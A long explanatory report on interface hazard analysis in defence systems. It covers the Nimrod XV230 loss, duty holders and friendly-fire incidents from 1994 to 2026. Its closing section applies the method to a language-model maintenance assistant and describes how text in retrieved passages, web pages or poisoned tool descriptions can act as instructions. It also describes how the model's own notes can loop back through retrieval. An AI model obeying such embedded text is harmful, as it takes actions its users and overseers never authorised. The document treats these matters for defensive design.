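The ministry needs at least two such people over the life of a system, one responsible for safety during the purchase and another during operation. The second builds on the first one's safety case and may need a separate safety case where the actual use differs from the use the first one covers. The boundary between buying and operating is therefore also an organisational interface, within the ministry.

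Three parts of the standard govern who does the work:

- **Clause 4.1.10** requires the contractor's safety plan to record where responsibility and accountability pass between the ministry, the contractor and any subcontractors that run their own safety management systems.
- **Clause 5.3** makes the contractor ensure, and provide assurance, that the whole supply chain meets the relevant requirements. The contractor has to define what each subcontractor must deliver and how it will audit them. The rules on interfaces also apply at the boundary with subcontractors.
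- **Clause 6.2** requires the contractor to take part in a *safety committee* with the ministry and other interested parties, and to help set one up if none exists.

The committee includes both the contractor, which usually knows the engineering, and the ministry, which knows how crews use the equipment, what else it will work with and how much risk is acceptable. If the contract includes support in service, the committee must approve changes before anyone makes them.

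A note to clause 6.2 comes closest to a British rule for unowned interface hazards. Under this note, committees working on connected products at the same time should collaborate and adjust the scope of analysis to reduce gaps and duplication. This would suit the doors and the stores computer if both were in development. It would help less with a rack that has been in service for 20 years, because its committee may have no current work to coordinate.

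The UK Ministry of Defence keeps corporate responsibility for safety, but lets whoever is competent and best placed manage a given risk, provided the contract clearly states who manages which risks. Contractors also have their own legal duties. Section 6 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires those who design, make or supply equipment for use at work to make it safe so far as is reasonably practicable, and they cannot claim the Crown's immunity from prosecution.

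### The loss of Nimrod XV230

XV230 was a Nimrod MR2, a patrol aircraft that the Royal Air Force was using to support ground forces in Afghanistan. On 2 September 2006 it caught fire minutes after refuelling in flight and crashed near Kandahar, killing all 14 people on board. The Ministry of Defence asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to examine the wider causes, and his report, *The Nimrod Review*, was published in October 2009.

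Fuel had reached a compartment beside the No. 7 tank, where the right wing meets the fuselage, and touched an exposed part of a hot-air duct. The fuel had probably overflowed from another tank during refuelling or leaked from a coupling or pipe.

Haddon-Cave traced the danger to three design changes over 20 years. Around 1969, the designers fitted a *cross-feed duct*, which carried hot air from a running engine to start the others. Around 1979, engineers added a branch to supply a cooling pack for the aircraft's equipment, so the duct was hot for much more of each flight. Around 1989, engineers fitted permanent equipment for refuelling in flight, which created a new way for fuel to escape.

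The overflow explanation does not require any part to have failed. A relief valve could discharge fuel from an overfull tank, as designed, and the fuel could run back along the fuselage towards a duct heated by the air it carried. In Redmond's terms, this is a proximity hazard. Someone writing an interface document for the fuel system or the air system alone would have had little reason to mention it.

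The ministry and its contractors had a good chance to deal with the danger between 2002 and 2005, when they prepared a safety case for the Nimrod. Three organisations shared the work. BAE Systems, which was responsible for the aircraft's design, identified and assessed the hazards in the first two phases. The ministry's Nimrod project team managed the contract and dealt with the remaining hazards in the third phase. QinetiQ, a defence research company, was the independent adviser.

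BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "Open" and about 30% "Unclassified". H73, the fire hazard from the hot-air duct, was in both groups. According to Haddon-Cave, the company gave the impression at handover meetings in 2004 that it had finished the task, and deliberately did not disclose how much remained.

The project team accepted the work without reading the reports carefully. It had put a relatively junior person in charge of the safety case, with too little supervision. It later rated hazard H73 as "Tolerable", which Haddon-Cave considered plainly wrong. QinetiQ supported the sign-off without reading any of the BAE Systems reports, and never made its role clear.

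Each organisation could therefore point to somebody else's check. The company had a customer who would review its work, the customer had an expert contractor and an independent adviser, and the adviser had two larger organisations that seemed satisfied. Haddon-Cave also blamed a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying, and years of cuts and reorganisation that had weakened the ministry's attention to airworthiness.

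Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. That is easier to judge in hindsight, and a team that examined H73 properly might still have underestimated it. But H73 was in the hazard log before the fire, so the main failure came after the hazard had been identified. One person with the duty and authority to close H73 properly would have helped more than additional guide words.

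### Duty holders

The ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority in April 2010 in response to the review, and the new regulator introduced *duty holders* for military flying. A duty holder is a named person who is personally accountable for risk to life from an activity. There are three levels. A delivery duty holder, such as the commander of an air station, answers to an operating duty holder, who answers to a senior duty holder at the head of the service. A duty holder who cannot make a risk tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable has to refer it upwards or stop the activity.

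The ministry later extended the idea beyond aviation. Its 2022 procedure on contracts still reserves decisions on tolerable risk for the duty holder, while the 2023 edition of Def Stan 00-56 uses the broader term "accountable person". A contract that draws on both documents should name the individual each term refers to.

Later experience suggests that naming responsible people is not enough. During trials of Ajax, a new British armoured vehicle, soldiers suffered from harmful noise and vibration, although the ministry had used duty holders for years. David King, the ministry's director of health and safety, reviewed the case in 2021 and found that the buying system did not give safety the same weight as cost, schedule and military capability. His finding concerns the culture around duty holders more than the arrangement itself, and it doesn't show whether safety would have been worse without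 them. It is also hard to judge the effect of duty holders from accident counts, because losses like XV230 are rare and the Nimrod MR2 left service in 2010.

Duty holding also works better when one duty holder is responsible for both sides of an interface. The operating duty holder for an aircraft can take charge of a hazard between its fuel and hot-air systems, because both are on the same aircraft. In the convoy example, the drone, the command post and the attack aircraft could have three different duty holders, and each might find the delay on their own link tolerable. Their common superior would have to make one of them responsible for the total delay.

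### Assigning the bay-door hazard

Suppose the door maker and the software firm are associate contractors, a third company integrates the aircraft, and the Air Force or the British ministry is the customer. They could divide the jobs as follows.

| Job | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Find the hazard and own the log entry | Integrator, if its contract includes Task 205 | Integrator, with an enhanced scope of analysis |
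| Supply the door's closing time | Door maker, under its contract or an associate agreement | Door maker, in its records for clause 7 |
| Design the lock | Door maker, after a contract change | Door maker, after a contract change |
| Settle a dispute over the change | Government program manager | Ministry, with advice from the safety committee |
| Accept the risk before the repair (1D, Serious) | Portfolio acquisition executive, once the user representative agrees | Accountable person, if the risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable |
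| Accept the risk after the repair (1E, Medium) | Program manager | The same accountable person, on new evidence |
| Restrict door movements until the repair | Operating command | Operating duty holder |

The third row is the most likely to fail in both countries. The integrator is responsible for the entry but cannot order the door maker to do anything, so the government has to change the door contract. If the two firms were subcontractors instead, the integrator could make the change itself.

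The acceptance rows differ in substance as well as in job titles. Under the American scheme, a less senior official can accept a risk with a lower rating. The British test depends on what reducing the risk further would cost. If a lock is cheap and effective, the accountable person could hardly judge the risk without it to be as low as reasonably practicable, even if a collision is very unlikely. An American official can weigh schedule as well as cost, and so has more freedom to accept the risk for a time.

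### IEC 63187, the draft international standard

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) is preparing a standard for defence programmes that divide work in this way. *IEC 63187* (Inge and Williams, 2023) describes systems whose elements come from different suppliers, follow different standards and are at different stages of their life cycles. *System Safety for Complex and Defence Systems* (Inge and Potiron, 2024) argues that current standards do not deal well with harm from unforeseen interactions between such elements. Inge works for the British defence ministry's purchasing organisation and Potiron for the arms maker KNDS.

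The draft of the first part, IEC's *Systems engineering* (2025), defines an interface as a "relationship across the boundary between two elements", and the elements can be organisations. A contract between two companies is therefore an interface, just as a cable between two computers is. The draft has separate requirements for buyers and suppliers, and these requirements include an annex that lists hazard ownership among its concepts. Programmes can apply the framework at each level of a system, so the door maker and the integrator could both use it. They could also keep the industry standards they already follow for individual parts.

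The draft covers hazards that come from what a system does or fails to do, and leaves the inherent hazards of its elements to product standards. The Nimrod fire shows that the two can be hard to separate, because the danger came partly from what the duct did and partly from the fuel being flammable. The draft also leaves the choice of analysis method to others, so a programme would still need a method such as guide words or STPA.

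The IEC circulated the draft on 5 September 2025, and voting closed on 28 November. *Integration of Human Factors into Complex System Safety* (Inge, Potiron and colleagues, 2025) still described it as a draft that December. So did DIN's *Systems engineering* (2026), the German edition of August 2026, which uses the 2025 text. A standards catalogue lists 4 April 2027 as the publication date of the European edition. Until then the text can change, and the IEC warns against using it for reference, so if an interface hazard needs an owner, the contract still has to name one.

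## Friendly-fire losses and the interfaces behind them

Friendly-fire losses are a useful test of interface hazard analysis because many occurred at the interfaces between separately run systems, and because military investigators have published accounts of several. *Fratricide* strictly means killing one's own or allied forces by friendly fire, but American investigators also use the word for attacks that everyone survived.

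### How identification friend or foe works and fails

Most of these cases involve identification friend or foe (IFF). An *interrogator* on the ground, on a ship or on another aircraft sends a coded radio question, and a *transponder* on the aircraft being identified should send back the right reply. IFF has five modes, which can work alone or in parallel, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the public summary of a Royal Air Force inquiry. Mode 1 uses an unencrypted code and Mode 4 an encrypted one.

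No IFF reply means "hostile". A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence can have many causes:

- The transponder is broken, switched off or without power.
- The aircraft and the interrogator are using different codes.
- The interrogator has no codes for that mode.
- The reply arrives, but software matches it to the wrong radar track or to none.
- The display shows an old reply or leaves out a new one.

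Only the first of these lies wholly within the aircraft, and even then the crew may not know about it.

Silence is especially weak evidence of hostility where enemies are rare. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missile engagements in the 2003 Iraq war at about 4,000 to 1. Suppose one friendly aircraft in 100 fails to reply (an invented figure) and enemy missiles never reply. There would be 40 silent friends for every silent enemy, so a silent contact would have a 1 in 41 chance of being hostile. Operators also look at speed, height and course, but these misled them too in 2003.

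### The British Tornado, 22 March 2003

The US Army sent its Patriot missile batteries to the war to shoot down ballistic missiles. The batteries had no assigned role against aircraft, but their crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success in Patriot's nine engagements of ballistic missiles.

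Tornado ZG710 was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. As it began its descent, a symbol on a Patriot battery's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The battery interrogated the track and got no reply. The crew fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

The RAF board of inquiry concluded that the aircraft's IFF had a fault. Ground crew had checked Mode 4 before the engines started, and a British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft had logged no problem. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the Tornado responded to any interrogation during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power supply failure, and some such failures did not trigger a cockpit warning. There were procedures for an aircraft returning without IFF, but a crew could follow them only if they knew the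 IFF had failed.

All coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, which should have been a backup, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it reached its battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board thought this might have made the codes harder to get. The missing equipment also left the crew without the wider picture of air traffic, which would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. Even with the codes loaded, Mode 1 might not have saved the aircraft, because a power failure that disabled Mode 4 could also have disabled Mode 1.

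Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as a missile partly because of its flight path. The programmers had based the classification criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado descending to land met those criteria. The board wanted much tighter criteria based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. It also found that the planners who wrote the return procedures had not considered where the Patriot batteries were.

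The other causes were training and the rules of engagement, which are not interface faults in the usual sense. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The rules of engagement let the crew fire in self-defence and did too little to protect a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified.

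US Central Command gave a narrower explanation, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules and was not negligent. The RAF board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but it listed the rules themselves as a contributory factor. Five of the board's eight factors concerned Patriot. The two investigations largely agree on the facts, but the RAF board looked further back from the launch for causes.

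Accounts differ on how long the Patriot crew had to decide. The RAF board put it at about one minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, puts it at less than 10 seconds. The figures may measure different intervals, such as the aircraft's whole time on the screen and the time after its final classification. The difference affects which safeguards were possible, since a crew with a minute could have radioed the neighbouring battery.

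The head of RAF Strike Command recommended a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure and a live check between each aircraft and a control authority after take-off. Both are good safeguards against a silent transponder, but neither would reveal that a particular battery had no Mode 1 codes.

### The F-16 and the Patriot radar

Two days later, an American F-16 attacked a Patriot battery. Central Command said at the time that the attack happened about 30 miles south of Najaf and hurt nobody. The Defense Science Board adds only that the battery was "believed to be an enemy surface-to-air missile system". Press reports from the period said the F-16's warning equipment had indicated that a missile radar was locked on to the aircraft.

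If those reports are right, the interface was the radar beam. The Patriot crew used it to scan the sky, but the pilot received it as a threat warning, which nobody on the ground had meant to send. In Redmond's terms, this is an interoperability hazard.

IFF helps little here, because a battery can interrogate an aircraft but a pilot generally cannot interrogate a radar on the ground, and must rely on being told where the friendly batteries are. The public evidence does not establish what this pilot had been told. The case still shows why an analyst should examine, for every pair of systems, how each could endanger the other. The Tornado's planners needed the batteries' positions to keep aircraft safe from Patriot, and the F-16's pilot needed the same information to avoid attacking a battery.

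### The Navy F/A-18, 2 April 2003

Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two Navy F/A-18s back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk* when a Patriot battery near Karbala mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile. *Friendly-Fire Incidents Are Nothing New In Modern Air Warfare* (Newdick, 2026) reports that the battery notified the air-defence coordination centre, which also designated the aircraft's path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. With matching reports, the operators at all three sites became "increasingly confident" that the threat was real. The centre ordered two launches, and White died.

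Agreement between reports is strong evidence only when the reports are independent. At the ratio of 4,000 friendly flights to one enemy missile, suppose that Patriot labels every missile correctly but also mislabels one friendly aircraft in 1,000 as a missile (an invented rate). After one battery reports a missile, the odds are still 4 to 1 that the contact is friendly. A second, independent report would change them to 250 to 1 in favour of a missile. But if the same flight path triggers the same rule in the same software, the odds stay near 4 to 1 after the second report.

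Both batteries were watching the same aircraft with Patriot's classification software, so their errors were probably far from independent. The operators made the natural mistake of treating the batteries' agreement as confirmation.

The Defense Science Board found that the air defence network lacked adequate links and could not reliably match tracks from different sensors. The board was right that Patriot batteries were too isolated, as the Tornado case shows. But adding links can also make it easier for errors to spread, as one did through the existing links in the F/A-18 case. A useful link there would have brought in different information, such as the Navy's record of where its aircraft were.

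### What the Army knew about Patriot

The weaknesses behind these losses had appeared before. Mode 4 had performed poorly in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that this had never led to a robust fix. Hawley found that a series of operational tests had also shown Patriot misclassifying tracks. Software upgrades did not fully correct the problem, and the operators' training did not cover it.

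Hawley's project began after Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, became concerned about operators' "absolute trust in automation". In 2004 the researchers read documents from the official inquiries, interviewed knowledgeable staff and watched crews train. They concluded that much of the problem came from decisions designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. As the Army automated more of Patriot, the crew's job changed from operating the system to supervising it, but the training still emphasised drills.

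The most important interface in this account is between the software and its operators. Developers assumed that operators would compensate for the software's known classification errors, but nobody tested that assumption, and the Army was teaching operators to trust the software. In the terms used for the door reports under Def Stan 00-56, the developers assumed a check that the operators had not guaranteed.

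Hawley calculated that fratricides made up 18% of engagements by American Patriot units, or 2 out of 11. The figure excludes the F-16's attack because Patriot did not fire. If the 11 engagements were a random sample, the underlying rate could lie between about 2% and 52% at 95% confidence. The percentage depends on how much the enemy fires. With 90 ballistic missiles instead of nine, and the same two friendly aircraft shot down, it would have been about 2%.

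The Defense Science Board put the number of friendly flights at 41,000, with 60 Patriot fire units on the ground, so units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. As with releases from the weapons bay, a tiny chance each time can add up. If the chance of a fatal mistake was one in two million per observation (an invented figure), the chance of at least one such mistake over three million observations was about 78%.

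Investigators mostly agreed that operators should have more control over the decision to fire. Hawley also wanted much deeper training, and the next major test supported this. In 2006 the Army tested new Patriot software with a larger command post, meant to give operators a better picture of the airspace. In conditions like those of 2003, crews still committed simulated fratricides "all-too-frequent[ly]", and their training had not gone as planned. Hawley is a human-factors specialist and could be expected to emphasize people, but the test result is hard to explain by software alone.

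More human control can also slow the response. Patriot's designers automated it to cope with heavy missile attacks, in which a crew may have only seconds to act. If the 10-second figure is right for the Tornado, a person without better information could have done little more than approve the computer's recommendation.

### The two Black Hawks, 14 April 1994

Two American F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The helicopters were carrying officers from several allied countries, Kurdish representatives and an American political adviser. The crew of an AWACS aircraft, a flying radar and control post, was supervising the area and knew the helicopters were there.

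According to Newdick, the F-15 pilots found two radar contacts but could not identify them electronically. They twice reported this to the AWACS, but nobody on board told them about the helicopters. Each pilot then made one visual pass. The lead pilot took the aircraft for Iraqi Hinds, partly because fuel tanks on the Black Hawks' sides resembled a Hind's stub wings. Each F-15 fired one missile.

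The Air Force's investigation found mismatches in codes, radios and responsibilities. The helicopters were using the Mode 1 code for flights outside the protected zone because nobody had told their crews that a different code applied inside it. The F-15s were checking for the inside code. The helicopters had also stayed on the radio frequency for aircraft on their way to the zone, while the fighters were on another, and the helicopters' radios could not use the fighters' jam-resistant mode. On the AWACS, one controller was responsible for aircraft approaching the zone and another for aircraft inside it, and the helicopters had entered the zone without a clear handover. Mode 4 should have worked regardless of the Mode 1 code, and investigators never fully settled why it did not.

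Apart from the Mode 4 puzzle, this case is the closest to the bay-door example. The transponders sent the codes their crews had set, and the radios worked on the frequencies their crews had chosen. The Army helicopters had apparently flown this way for a long time without harm, which would have made the arrangement look safe.

Weak command and discipline also contributed. The AWACS crew had the information and did not use it, and investigators judged the visual passes insufficient. The Air Force barred the two pilots from flying for three years, which did not fix the problem with the codes, and gave three members of the AWACS crew similar punishments. *Iran war* (Abraham, 2026) reports that a later review by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, found a chain of failures in command, communication, coordination and identification.

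### The GPS receiver, 5 December 2001

An American B-52 dropped a 2,000-pound satellite-guided bomb on a command post north of Kandahar, killing three American soldiers and several of their Afghan allies. The bomb went to the coordinates its crew had given it, but these were for the command post instead of the Taliban position nearby.

The most detailed early explanation came from an unnamed senior defence official quoted in the *Washington Post* in March 2002. An air controller on the ground had used a hand-held GPS receiver to work out the target's latitude and longitude in minutes and seconds for a Navy fighter. The B-52's crew needed the position in decimal degrees, so the controller calculated it again. Then the battery died. The receiver was designed to show its own location when it restarted after a battery change, and the controller read those coordinates to the bomber's crew.

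The two aircraft used different coordinate formats, which had forced an extra calculation. The restart then replaced a target's coordinates with those of a friendly position, in the same format. The new coordinates were valid, current and precise, so no format check could have caught the error. The bomber's crew would have needed to compare them with the positions of friendly troops.

The official called this a training problem, and a controller who knew about the restart would probably have noticed. But MIL-STD-882E puts training in the lowest category of safeguards. If the receiver had clearly labelled its own position, or required the user to confirm a target after a restart, safety would not have depended on a tired person's memory in combat. Displaying the receiver's own position was reasonable for navigation, since most users who switch on a GPS receiver want to know where they are,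 but it became dangerous when the same display was used to supply coordinates for a weapon.

### USS *Gettysburg*, December 2024

The cruiser *Gettysburg* was responsible for air defence in the group of ships around the carrier *Harry S. Truman*. On the night of 21 December 2024, Greenwich time, it fired two missiles at two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier. The Navy released its 152-page investigation report a year later. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* both quote it at length.

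The carrier's aircraft had attacked Houthi forces in Yemen that evening. Link 16, the network ships and aircraft use to share positions, was down for about three hours afterwards. The Houthis struck back with drones and missiles sooner than expected, so commanders reassigned some aircraft to defend the ships. The change surprised *Gettysburg*'s captain, who called superiors to object. The ship's crew came to believe that all friendly aircraft had landed.

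The ship's crew labelled the returning Super Hornets "unknown" and then mistook them for anti-ship missiles. The two aviators in the first aircraft ejected just before a missile hit it. A second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the second aircraft. The crew also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire. Somebody radioed, "Stop shooting at us", but the officer supervising the battle did not give the order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

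Link 16 had been degraded for weeks, and the ship's IFF had several intermittent faults. It showed old data, left out some replies, and failed to match replies to tracks in the fleet's shared radar picture. The crew had not properly reported these faults up the chain of command, and the people on watch did not know the IFF was malfunctioning. Investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that the IFF and Link 16 were working properly. A complete IFF failure might have been safer, because the crew would have known not to rely on it.

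Other sources of information were also weak. *Gettysburg* had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and a radar aircraft overhead had equipment trouble. The ship had operated with the rest of the group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had taken no part in planning the strike.

The investigators held the captain responsible and judged the decision to fire neither responsible nor prudent. They also accepted that earlier decisions, some beyond the captain's control, had limited the options, and that people at several levels could have prevented the loss. The narrower summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the loss to a lack of joint training, "forceful backup" on the cruiser and cohesion in the group, and mentions no equipment fault.

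That omission is hard to justify. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected other ships, and another said that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the Aegis combat system. The summary is right about the crew, who missed steps that would have stopped the launch. But someone who read only the summary would not learn that better-trained crews on other ships had been working with the same defect.

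Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, admitted failing to assess "the total risk accumulated" in the group. Hazard logs often have the same weakness. If the IFF, Link 16 and the radar have separate entries, each risk can look tolerable even though together they leave the ship unable to recognise its own aircraft.

### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz, 2026

US Central Command's (CENTCOM's) *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) reports that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es on 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, and that all six crew members survived. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that a Kuwaiti fighter may have been responsible. An analyst would need to know which it was, because a missile battery and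 a fighter pilot get their information through different interfaces. CENTCOM does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026, and the case is too recent for firm conclusions.

On 4 December 2026, an American aircraft brought down an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz. The pilot ejected and survived. CENTCOM's preliminary assessment attributes the loss to "incorrect targeting" (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*), and a full investigation is under way. Abraham reports that the Pentagon is adopting this phrase in place of "friendly fire". The new term describes only the last step in an accident, so it would apply equally to the B-52's bomb, the Patriot launches and the *Gettysburg*'s missiles, even though those incidents had quite different causes.

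### Which analysis could have exposed the hazards

Each of the six older cases suggests a question that an existing method could have raised. The pairings are judgements made after the event.

| Case | Flow to examine | Question | Most promising method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | IFF reply from aircraft to battery | Can replies stop without the crew knowing? | Guide word "omission", with a failure modes analysis of the transponder |
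| F-16 | Radar beam from battery to aircraft | What will a pilot take the signal to mean? | Task 209 |
| F/A-18 in 2003 | Missile reports between batteries and centre | Can one error produce two matching reports? | Common-cause review under Task 205 |
| Black Hawks | Codes, radio calls and handovers | Do both sides use the same code and frequency, and who is in control? | N-squared diagram and interface documents |
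| B-52 | Coordinates from receiver to controller | What does the display show after a restart? | Guide word "value", applied to start-up |
| *Gettysburg* | IFF and Link 16 data to the watch team | How would the team know that data were old or missing? | Guide words "late" and "omission", applied to degraded states |

Control-loop analysis would also suit most of these losses, since in each case the person who fired had misunderstood the situation. It would have been particularly useful for the Black Hawk shootdown, where the controllers' responsibilities were part of the problem.

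Interface analysis would not have removed every cause. A rule that made the Patriot crew wait might have saved the Tornado despite its silent transponder, and a longer look might have saved the Black Hawks. One way to separate the causes is to ask whether a well-trained crew with the same equipment and information would probably have avoided the loss. In the B-52 case, such a crew probably would have, if its training covered the restart. The Navy F/A-18 case is much less clear, because the operators had two matching reports and little evidence against them.

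Interface design is never fully separate from training, because designers make assumptions about how operators will be trained. If only experts can use a display safely, somebody has to record expertise as an interface requirement and check that the armed forces can supply experts.

People already knew about Mode 4's problems, Patriot's misclassifications and the *Gettysburg*'s faulty IFF, so finding the hazard was not always the difficult part. As with the Nimrod's fire hazard, someone with the responsibility and authority to get the problem fixed would have helped more than another analysis.

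### The limits of accident reports as evidence

Hindsight makes causes look more obvious than they were. Once investigators know that a transponder failed, every missed chance to notice it stands out, but the crews were also dealing with many other warnings that came to nothing. Hawley describes trying not to judge earlier work on Patriot by later standards, but also describes a situation in which the 2003 incidents were "almost inevitable". Some loss may have been likely over 41,000 flights, but that does not mean anybody could have identified these two in advance.

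*Selection* is a bigger problem for estimating risk. If one flight in 100 had a silent transponder, there would have been about 410 such flights in the Iraq war, including the Tornado's. The others would have landed safely and left no accident report, so no one can tell from the reports how much a silent transponder adds to the danger. Near misses are also hard to count. The public might never have heard about the second and third Super Hornets if the *Gettysburg* had not hit the first.

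Secrecy and institutional interests affect what reaches the public. The full Defense Science Board report is classified, and even with classified briefings, the board's members often lacked the data to establish exact causes. The Navy blacked out many of the *Gettysburg* conclusions. In the Tornado case, the American announcement stressed the British transponder, while most of the factors the British board identified concerned the American missile system. Later accounts can also introduce errors. Newdick writes that the Tornado took self-defence actions, but according to the Ministry of Defence summary, the Patriot crew fired in self-defence.

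Accident reports also cannot show how often hazard analysis works. If an analyst discovers that a transponder can fail without warning and engineers add an alert light, there is no loss to investigate. In all the cases collected here, analysis was missing, incomplete or ignored. They are also a poor test of the current American standard, because the Department of Defense added Task 209 only in 2012, after the losses of 1994, 2001 and 2003.

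Exercises and operational tests are a better source of rates, because evaluators know the true identity of every aircraft and can count the mistakes that crews catch as well as those they miss. Exercises exposed the weakness of Mode 4 before the war, and the 2006 test showed that Patriot crews were still misidentifying aircraft after it. The results depend on how realistic the scenario is and how well the crews have trained, but evaluators can rerun the same scenario after an interface is changed and see whether the mistakes become less common.

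## A language model's inputs: retrieval sources and other text it reads

An analyst can examine a language model the same way as a bay door, by listing what passes between the elements, asking how each flow can go wrong, and tracing the result to a mishap. No defence standard prescribes this analysis in full, so applying the standards' terms to a model is an inference.

This invented example concerns the same aircraft as the bay-door example. A maintenance assistant answers engineers' questions from manuals and old fault reports, opens and closes work orders through tools, and sends job summaries to an application that plans which aircraft will be available. An engineer refitting a bay door asks how tightly to fasten the hinge bolts. If they are loose, the door could come off in flight. The current manual, issue 8, gives 45 newton metres. Issue 7 gave 35, before the maker changed the bolts.

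### How retrieved text reaches the model

The model has no direct connection to the manuals. An orchestrating program fetches text and puts it before the model:

1. Before anyone asks a question, software cuts the manuals and fault reports into passages and stores them in a document index. Each passage gets a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. When the engineer asks a question, the program searches the index, which returns the few passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question.
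3. The program joins its standing instructions, the descriptions of the tools, the question and the passages into one text, and sends it to the model.
4. The model produces an answer or a tool call.
5. If it produces a tool call, the program passes the call to a tool server, adds the result to the text and runs the model again.

The search in step 2 ranks passages by similarity, which is a poor guide to whether they are current. The two issues of the manual probably describe the hinge in almost the same words, so the search won't reliably put issue 8 first.

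### The grid for the maintenance assistant

Eight elements make 56 directed cells. As before, outputs go in rows and inputs in columns.

| To engineer | To program | To model | To index | To tool server | To records | To planning | To website |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ENGINEER** | Questions, approvals | – | – | – | Fault reports | – | – |
| Answers, approval requests | **PROGRAM** | All the text it reads | Searches | Tool calls | – | Job summaries | – |
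| – | Answers, tool calls | **MODEL** | – | – | – | – | – |
| – | Passages | – | **INDEX** | – | – | – | – |
| – | Tool descriptions, results | – | – | **TOOL SERVER** | Changes to work orders | – | Page requests |
| – | – | – | Fault reports, work orders | Fault reports, work orders | **RECORDS** | Order status | – |
| Schedule | – | – | – | – | – | **PLANNING** | – |
| – | – | – | – | Page text | – | – | **WEBSITE** |

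Seventeen cells have an entry. The index's column has a gap because nothing on the grid supplies the manuals. Some technical library must load them and remove the old issues, so that library determines whether issue 7 is still in the index. Adding the library as a ninth element would create 16 more cells.

The grid also contains an easily overlooked loop. The model can write text into a work order through a tool, the records system copies the work order to the index, and the program can later retrieve it as a passage. If the model wrote "35 newton metres" in a closing note, a later search could return that note alongside issue 7. The two would seem to confirm each other, as the two Patriot batteries did in the Navy F/A-18 case.

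### Many flows, one stream of text

The model's input can contain text from every element on the grid except the planning application, including the model's own earlier output. The model looks like the simplest element because it has only one input cell and one output cell.

In the bay-door design, the position report and the release command travel separately. A false report can mislead the stores computer, but nothing in the report can serve as a release command. A language model, by contrast, receives the developers' instructions, the engineer's question, a manual passage and a web page as one sequence of words, and any of them can contain something that reads like an order.

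Even without an attacker, a data interface can become a command interface if the model treats text it reads as an instruction. Suppose a manual passage ends with "close the work order after inspection". The writer was addressing the engineer, but the model might follow the instruction and close the order before anyone has done the inspection.

Developers reduce the problem by marking where each source begins and ends, and by training models to prioritize the developers' and user's instructions over text from elsewhere. The training creates a tendency that developers have to measure by testing, because they can't inspect it as they would a separate wire.

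A hazard can therefore enter in one part of the grid and leave in another. Text from the website passes through the tool server and the program to the model. The model then produces a tool call, which passes back through the program and the tool server to the maintenance records. Every message along the way can be correctly formatted, so an analyst who checked the cells one at a time would probably approve them all.

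### Tool schemas and interface control documents

A tool's *schema*, a machine-readable statement of the inputs it takes and their types, is its closest equivalent to an interface control document (ICD). A common way to supply schemas is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that connects language-model applications to outside data sources and tools. In MCP, each tool has a unique name and a description of its schema, and the model decides when to call it (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026).

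For a tool that looks up torque values, the schema might settle the following.

| Subject | What the schema fixes | What it can leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Name | The tool is "find torque" | Which manuals it searches |
| Type | The torque is a number | Newton metres or pound-feet |
| Format | The issue date has a year, month and day | Whether that issue is still in force |
| Meaning | A description in ordinary words | Whether "current" means the newest issue or the newest for this aircraft |
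| Freshness | Nothing, unless the developer adds a date | How old the index may be |
| Authority | Nothing | Whether the model may act on instructions in the result |

A careful developer can cover most of the right-hand column in the tool's description. The ICD for the bay doors had similar gaps in meaning and timing. The problem in the last row is new, because nobody needed to specify that a door report must not contain instructions.

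The owners on both sides of an interface approve an ICD, whereas a tool server's owner can write the schema alone. Engineers read an ICD, but the model itself reads a tool's description, so an attacker who controls the description can put instructions in it. Security researchers call this *tool poisoning*. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) finds significant weaknesses in MCP implementations, particularly on the client side, which here is the orchestrating program.

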